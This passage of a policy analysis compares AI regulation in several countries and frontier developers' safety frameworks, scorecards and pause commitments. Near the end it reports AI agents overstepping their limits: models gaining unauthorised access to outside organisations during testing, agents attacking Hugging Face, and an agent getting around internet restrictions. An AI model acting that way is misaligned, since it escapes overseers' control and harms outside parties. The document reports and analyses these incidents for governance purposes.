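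Like California's law, the Korean act centres on the company's own risk management, but the company reports to a ministry that can specify how developers should carry out their duties. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That fine won't influence a frontier developer, so the act's effect depends on the ministry's orders and on how much a company values the Korean market.

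Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls on businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful cases and offer guidance, but it contains no penalties. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries adopted a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, under which developers should write and disclose their own risk management policies. Japan's general position also appears in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, whose signatories want an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". That statement concerns economic policy and should not be read as a view on frontier frameworks.

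China relies more on standards written by government bodies. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and registration with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. The accompanying technical standard is unusually specific. For example, a provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

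This is close to a uniform rule, since every company must meet the same pass mark. But the questions mostly concern political content, discrimination and other harmful chatbot output, which are easier to score than a model's ability to design a pathogen. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover the internal use that worries American and European regulators. For loss of control and help with weapons, China has so far relied mainly on guidance, including the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025.

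The table includes the European Union for comparison and marks the American bills as proposals.

| Government | Who writes the standard | Who checks it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, executive branch | The NSA for the cyber threshold; each company for its own controls | Federal testers, if the company agrees; an auditor the company hires | No |
| United States, FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Each large developer | Licensed verification organisations | Only if Congress passes it |
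| United States, Hawley-Blumenthal bill (proposed) | The Department of Energy | The Department of Energy | Only if Congress passes it |
| European Union | Each developer, within the Code of Practice's requirements | The AI Office and outside evaluators | The AI Act binds; signing the Code is voluntary |
| Britain | Each company | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | No |
| South Korea | Each developer, by methods the ministry can specify | The Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes, with small fines |
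| Japan | The government in guidelines; companies in their own policies | The government can investigate and advise | No penalties |
| China | Government bodies and a national standards committee | The provider's assessment and the authorities | Yes for public services; mostly guidance on catastrophic risks |

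## How the developers' written frameworks compare

Most governments still let developers decide where to set thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one, so a lot depends on what each company has written in its framework. Most frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, promise safeguards and leave the final decision to executives. Few give outsiders a firm right to check on the company. But the companies set their thresholds at different points, and some commit to acting where others only reserve the option.

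### Seven frameworks side by side

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. OpenAI still appears to be using the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025.

For the other five developers, the tables in this section rely on comparisons by METR and in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Those entries describe the frameworks as of December 2025, and the companies may have revised them since. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

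| Developer | Edition | Main risks covered | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Keeps or strengthens its protections and publishes its assessment of the risk |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
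| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated research; misalignment | Fits safeguards to the risk; has conditions for halting release |
| Meta | As of December 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Critical: stops development if it can't reduce the risk |
| xAI | August 2025 | CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | May temporarily shut the system down |
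| Microsoft | As of December 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Chooses safeguards by rating, from low to critical; has conditions for halting release |
| Amazon | As of December 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated research | Applies safeguards; has conditions for halting release |

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to classify Astra as Critical. Anthropic covers them in the separate document it publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, also has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Comparing only the voluntary documents therefore makes both companies' coverage look narrower than it is.

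The companies differ more in what they promise to do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats.

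Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. This would probably require tighter security for model weights. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own, so it commits itself to less than it thinks would keep the risk reliably low.

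Meta says it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. xAI says only that it "may" shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta's promise is firmer, but its threshold is harder to reach because the model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

### Where the thresholds lie

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each have a threshold for a model that substantially helps people with a basic or moderate technical education make a known biological weapon. Google DeepMind's threshold defines attackers by their resources ("low to medium resourced actors") rather than their education. A model meets it only if its help also adds to expected harm at a severe scale.

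The developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Suppose a rival has released a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and OpenAI and Meta then each build an equally capable one. OpenAI's model crosses OpenAI's High threshold because nothing in 2021 offered that help, but Meta's model may not reach Meta's critical threshold because an attacker could use the rival's model instead.

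The companies are also far apart on automated AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 9. Twice the speed means two such years of progress in one:

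(3 × 3) × (3 × 3) = 81

One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement is met when a full generation of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, a year at five times the normal speed would bring a 9^5-fold gain, or about 59,000-fold. A speed-up could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold long before it crossed OpenAI's. The previous edition of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

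Precise thresholds also have problems. In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other sources of progress slowed enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. It reasoned that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research without meeting the threshold. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to define, but outsiders can at least see the definition and dispute it.

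### Internal models and outside review

| Developer | Before public release | Outside review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Reports cover some internal models | Required for the most capable models if the public report is heavily redacted; roughly yearly check of procedures | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Critical safeguards apply during development | Security audits for High models; most other outside testing at its discretion | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse decisions |
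| Google DeepMind | Has conditions for halting development | Optional and advisory | Governance bodies it does not name |
| Meta | Has conditions for halting development | Outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team |
| xAI | No conditions for halting development | May share unredacted documents with vetted testers or agencies | Not clearly stated |
| Microsoft | Has conditions for halting development | No firm commitment to an outside audit | Designated senior executives |
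| Amazon | No conditions for halting development | No substantive outside check of safeguards | Senior leaders receive results above a threshold |

A framework's rules on halting development are only a rough guide to how it treats internal use, because a company can stop training a model and still let its engineers use it.

Anthropic addresses internal use more directly. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The report must cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic makes this determination between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. An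 internal model whose only new danger was help with biological weapons would not trigger the requirement.

OpenAI has recently gone further in practice than its Preparedness Framework requires. In November, it said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment. These are useful protections against a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, but the framework doesn't contain them, so OpenAI could drop them without amending the framework.

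Anthropic's rules on outside review are detailed but apply narrowly. A full outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the redactions meet this test. The trust can also request a review at any time, though that review may be private.

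When a review takes place, Anthropic gives at least one outside organisation the report with almost nothing removed and asks for public comments within 30 days. The organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the comments before acting. About once a year, it also commissions a separate check of whether it followed its own procedures, but that check doesn't assess whether its decisions were sound.

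### Developers without a published framework

Stelling and colleagues named six signatories of the Seoul pledge that had not published a framework by early 2026. Three are Chinese developers (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), and the others are Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

Chinese companies have also made joint promises. METR's index of frameworks links to an article from Carnegie, a think tank, on how China's AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul commitments. Outsiders can hold a company to such a pledge, but the pledge does not replace the company's own thresholds and procedures.

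DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published frameworks or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what test result would make either company hold a model back, though both may still test their models carefully. Some companies outside the United States have published frameworks, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their study, scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that combined emerging AI practice with risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They fall into four equally weighted areas:

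- identification, or finding the risks and working out how they could cause harm
- analysis, or deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds to match
- treatment, or reducing the risks and checking that the safeguards keep working
- governance, or who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it

A framework could score from 0% (no mention of the subject) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

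| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
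| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because of the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, often by learning from accidents, and some of those practices may not suit AI. Anthropic's score of 34% does not measure how close its framework comes to adequate safety.

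When identifying risks, companies concentrate on dangers they already know about. None commits to open-ended testing for unknown ones, although the 2023 trial version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk. Meta comes closest, with periodic workshops on new threats and a provision for adding "entirely new risk domains". Companies also rarely describe how a disaster would unfold. xAI is an exception and lists five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon.

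Risk analysis is the weakest area. No company states how likely a disaster would have to be before it became unacceptable. xAI's framework, for example, refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse, but doesn't specify what probability of such a disaster would be too high. No company sets a numerical target for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

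Within risk treatment, the frameworks differ most on the security of model weights. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards the company uses, and scores 74%. In its framework, xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", and it scores zero. The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%, because companies mostly describe research they are doing or hope to do.

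Governance has the highest ceiling and the largest gap between the ceiling and the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from other industries, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That seems right, because a developer can appoint an internal auditor without any scientific progress. Even so, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

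Small differences in the overall ranking mean little. Anthropic ranks above OpenAI only because of its governance score. Across the other three areas, OpenAI averages about 33% and Anthropic 29%. Meta and Google DeepMind tie on those three areas. The graders' organisation, SaferAI, disclosed in the study that it helped G42 write its framework, which finished third. That help gives G42's framework an advantage on the graders' criteria.

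The study also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety measures. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite in February and has amended the new policy four times since.

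Anthropic's current framework might score higher or lower than version 2.2. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and it now specifies how often it reports rather than how often it tests. Version 2.2 scored 100% on testing frequency. But Anthropic now lets its outside reviewers publish their criticism if they protect confidential information, which might improve on the zero that all twelve frameworks scored for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

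The study scored OpenAI's 2025 framework, which still appears to apply. It also scored version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and the August 2025 edition of xAI's. It did not score Anthropic's compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy.

### What the peer ceiling means

The "peer ceiling" of 54% is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose company A scores 75 and 0 on two equally weighted criteria, while company B scores 0 and 50:

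- A's average is (75 + 0) / 2 = 37.5
- B's average is (0 + 50) / 2 = 25
- the ceiling is (75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5

Neither company scores close to 62.5, but a third company could reach it by copying A on the first criterion and B on the second. The real ceiling is three times the median, so most companies could greatly strengthen their frameworks by adopting commitments that rivals have already published. This weakens the claim that such commitments are too risky or premature to put in writing.

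It does not show that one company could keep all of them at once, since some may conflict in practice. For example, Naver's framework provides for evaluations every three months, but Anthropic abandoned a three-month schedule in 2024 because it led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. A company that copied the most frequent schedule might test less thoroughly.

Some promises were also easier for the companies that made them, because a developer whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can promise strict measures without expecting to need them soon. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier leaders: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

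The calculation may also make the ceiling slightly too high, because picking the best of twelve scores tends to select ones that were too generous. Part of the ceiling is also based on the Anthropic policy that no longer applies. But an error of several points would leave it far above the median of 18%. The ceiling is good evidence that companies can write stronger frameworks, but weaker evidence that they can carry them out.

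### Why the rankings disagree

SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, also rated Google DeepMind higher than Meta in its winter 2025 edition.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each ranking measures. They counted only what a company had written in its framework. Meta's framework is more explicit about threat scenarios and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also cover evidence such as safety research and the reports published with models. Stelling and colleagues describe the Future of Life Institute's index as using 33 indicators in six domains, with frameworks making up only one part.

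A broad index is the better guide to which company takes safety more seriously, because a company can do careful work and describe it badly. SaferAI's scores are more useful to a regulator that wants to know which promises it could enforce. Neither can fully replace an inspection. A framework's score does not fall when the company ignores the framework, and xAI released Grok 4 without the report its framework had led people to expect. A company can also score well with a threshold that is far too high, because SaferAI checked whether commitments existed rather than whether they were well designed.

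METR took a third approach, recording which of nine elements each framework contained without giving scores. This avoids many arguments about grading but can make a weak framework look complete. For example, METR counted xAI among the eleven companies that address the security of model weights, based on a single vague statement that SaferAI gave no credit.

### Which commitments are common and which are rare

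All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the document. Nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven address the need to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and the other five's failure to do so is a serious omission.

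Firm commitments are much rarer. Only OpenAI and Naver clearly give a board-level committee responsibility for AI risk, and only Anthropic and G42 firmly commit to regular outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. In SaferAI's study, the highest score on halting development when safeguards fall short was 50%, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI reached. Anthropic's score was based on a policy it has since replaced.

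A few commitments appear in only one of the frameworks that SaferAI scored:

- Anthropic has an executive dedicated to carrying out its policy, and an oversight body outside its board. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.
- G42 has a management committee dedicated to AI risk.
- Google DeepMind covers all four of the dangers that SaferAI suggests: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research.

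These are mostly ordinary management practices that a rival could adopt quickly. No company committed to an acceptable probability of disaster, a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, or a systematic search for unknown dangers, all of which are harder to adopt.

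## Whether developers keep their commitments when rivals do less

Researchers have checked how well developers kept the pledges they made to governments in the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Many companies fell short or published too little for outsiders to tell. Several of the largest developers have since rewritten their policies so that their promises depend partly on what rivals do.

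### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that made the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's wording. For instance, they divided the commitment to protect model weights into three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it.

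A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest with their co-authors. The table shows the share of available points each company earned overall and on three of the commitments.

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Security of model weights | Rewards for reporting flaws |
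|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| IBM | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Salesforce | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Palantir | 47% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cohere | 43% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
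| Scale AI | 40% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Adobe | 37% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Inflection AI | 37% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Stability AI | 37% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 53% | 35% | 23% | 34% |

Model weight security had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues also give a lower figure for it, 17%, because Palantir scores zero in their summary but full marks in their detailed results.

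A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose its security measures. But at least one company earned each of the three points for protecting weights, so the others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

Some high scores are weak evidence that companies keep their commitments. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models can do, but companies would do this anyway to sell their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

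The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what those companies would have done without a pledge. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the commitments changed what companies do.

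### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul pledge was easier to check because it required each company to publish a framework by February 2025. The Midas Project found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, did not meet all of the pledge's terms. But it also found strengths in the published policies, many of which specifically addressed biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

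Mistral had clearly failed, because it had published no framework. Other cases are harder to judge, because a company that promises to act when risks become "unacceptable" can always claim that they haven't. Stelling and colleagues had the same problem with the frameworks they scored, whose wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

### The chemical industry's experience

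The chemical industry has tried similar self-regulation for much longer. American companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after accidents had badly damaged the industry's reputation. The worst accident killed thousands of people at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained over 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to verify the results. During the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

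In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the business-school researchers King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used data on toxic emissions from individual plants, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, then combined the results for each company.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. That gap was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They also acknowledged that members might look dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

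The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period studied. Without the comparison with non-members, it would have been easy to credit Responsible Care with the reduction.

King and Lenox suggest that a programme without penalties can become a "smoke screen". Careless companies join and benefit from the reputation of careful ones, and outsiders find it harder to tell them apart. The nuclear industry had a stronger system, in which its association twice shared its assessment of a member with the federal regulator. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

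The Seoul pledge resembles Responsible Care in that companies set their own thresholds and face no penalty for missing them. The most prominent developers did best in the White House scores, which may seem more encouraging, but those scores measure what companies published. King and Lenox could measure pollution, whereas nobody has comparable data on how much danger each AI developer creates.

King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the better programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use outside parties to check compliance. Responsible Care improved, and King cites a federal report that gave some of the credit to his research with Lenox.

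### Clauses that depend on competitors

A developer that keeps a costly promise while its rivals ignore theirs may lose business without making the world much safer. Some developers have therefore added competitor clauses to their frameworks.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that such a release has happened, concludes that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledges the change. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this.

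Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. The clause could let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stop only 50%. OpenAI would still be more protective than the rival, and it could argue that the overall risk had barely changed because anyone who failed with its model could use the rival's. The least careful developer would then influence how careful OpenAI has to be. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause was among the main targets of criticism when the framework came out.

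Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a public acknowledgement at that step, so a rival's carelessness could affect the decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers do something similar. Unlike OpenAI, it does not list conditions it must meet before doing less than the framework recommends.

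Anthropic wrote in February 2026 of its recommendations for the whole industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to stay in line with them only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic also promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The July edition still contains an appendix on these commitments.

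OpenAI therefore makes a strict promise that it may relax, while Anthropic makes a weaker one that it may strengthen. If every rival behaved badly, the two might end up with similar safeguards, but OpenAI would have to explain publicly why it had lowered its standards, while Anthropic could keep its own as they were. But Anthropic's clause gives its rivals a reason to improve, since they would know that it had promised to join them.

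### Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 has no such requirement.

Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the overall risk. If it paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

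Anthropic also said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.

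Anthropic gave two other reasons. Federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

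The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, described its initial reaction as "rather negative" but stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards.

Anthropic's practical argument is weaker than it looks. If no company can secure a very dangerous model on its own, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop until someone could, which is why its critics valued the promise to stop. A company can also keep that promise when test results are unclear by treating the model as dangerous, as Anthropic had already done for biological weapons.

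The argument about competition depends on whether staying at the frontier lets Anthropic reduce risk by more than it adds by speeding up the race. Outsiders can't easily check this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly. It said it could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, which would have kept the promise in name only. But its new position fits poorly with the Seoul pledge, in which companies promised not to develop a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. That pledge has no exception for competition, although companies can revise the thresholds if they explain why.

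The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Its reviewers said that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers that publish their model weights. Neither point casts much doubt on the finding about pauses, which anyone can check in Anthropic's case by comparing the old and new policies.

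### Why a promise may not hold

In a simple game that illustrates the problem, developers A and B each have a model that needs more safety work, and each can hold its model back or ship it now. The numbers are illustrative and show how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A ships | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

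If developer B waits, developer A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 1 by shipping and 0 by waiting. A gets 1 more by shipping in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore ship and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. A promise to wait doesn't change this outcome if there is no penalty for breaking it.

Suppose a developer that ships early faces a penalty. The expected penalty is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If this exceeds 1, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does. A reputation for caution worth more than 1 in customers or recruits would have the same effect.

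The penalty has to apply to both developers. If only A faces an expected penalty of 1.5, A waits and B ships. A then gets 0 and B gets 4, and A would have done better without the rule. Anthropic says it wants to avoid this situation, but the payoffs cover only the developers, and the public might still be safer with one dangerous model on the market than with two.

The result changes if shipping alone yields 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrust a developer that rushes while its rival waits. A now prefers to wait if B waits, since 3 is better than 2, but still prefers to ship if B ships. Matching promises to wait can therefore hold, because neither developer gains by being the only one to break them.

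But each developer must expect the other to keep its word. If A thinks there is a probability q that B will wait, the expected payoffs are:

- waiting: 3q
- shipping: 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

Waiting is better only if q is above one half. Under the original payoffs, shipping is better by 1 for every value of q, so trust alone would not make waiting the better choice.

Repeated releases can also help, even under the original payoffs. Suppose each developer keeps waiting while the other waits, but ships in every later round if the other breaks the agreement. A developer that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better by keeping the agreement if it values each round at more than a third as much as the one before it. But the threat deters cheating only if the other developer would notice it, and if one early release doesn't create a lead so large that later rounds no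 longer matter. Rapid progress in automated AI research could create such a lead.

### How large a fine would need to be

Fines deter developers from breaking their commitments only if they are large compared with the gain. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by breaking a commitment and releasing a profitable model earlier. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the developer would still be $99 million better off even if the state were certain to find out. California would have to count more than 100 separate violations for the fines to exceed the gain.

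The European Union's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is very different. For a developer with a turnover of $60 billion, the fine could reach $1.8 billion:

- maximum fine: 0.03 × $60 billion = $1.8 billion
- chance of paying it at which the breach stops being worthwhile: $100 million / $1.8 billion ≈ 5.6%

If the developer thinks its chance of being caught and fined the maximum is higher than that, it would expect to lose money on the breach. But a regulator may impose much less than the maximum. If the fine were a tenth of it, or $180 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 56% for the breach to be unprofitable. The Commission has admitted that it learned of some incidents from the press, so companies may not expect it to detect that large a share of breaches.

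Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a different way to bind every competitor. Congress would require large developers to join an industry body that writes safety rules under a government agency's supervision, so no developer could gain an advantage by staying out. The body would work like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, and could fine a developer or suspend a model.

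Developers sometimes held back in 2026 when no law required it, so Thomas goes too far in arguing that competition left Anthropic "no choice" but to abandon its commitments.

### Restraint before the July break-in

The clearest example from before the break-in at Hugging Face is Anthropic's decision to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of selling it to everyone. Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of them across nearly every major operating system and browser, and a run could cost under $50.

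Anthropic showed restraint because of what the model could do, before it had caused a public disaster. But Anthropic only limited the model's release and did not pause development, and it had no close rival with the same abilities at the time. A developer with a clear lead loses less by waiting than one whose competitor is about to ship. The limit also couldn't prevent accidents during testing, when Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations.

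Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under export control rules, citing national security. By then the government was making the decision to hold back the model, so that decision is little evidence of whether Anthropic would have kept it off the market.

The retreat from promises to pause also happened during this period. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its index doesn't cover anything developers did after the break-in.

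### Restraint after the break-in

OpenAI slowed its work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It first paused training for two weeks in August. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in another training run had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause training, evaluation and other work with tools on its most capable models.

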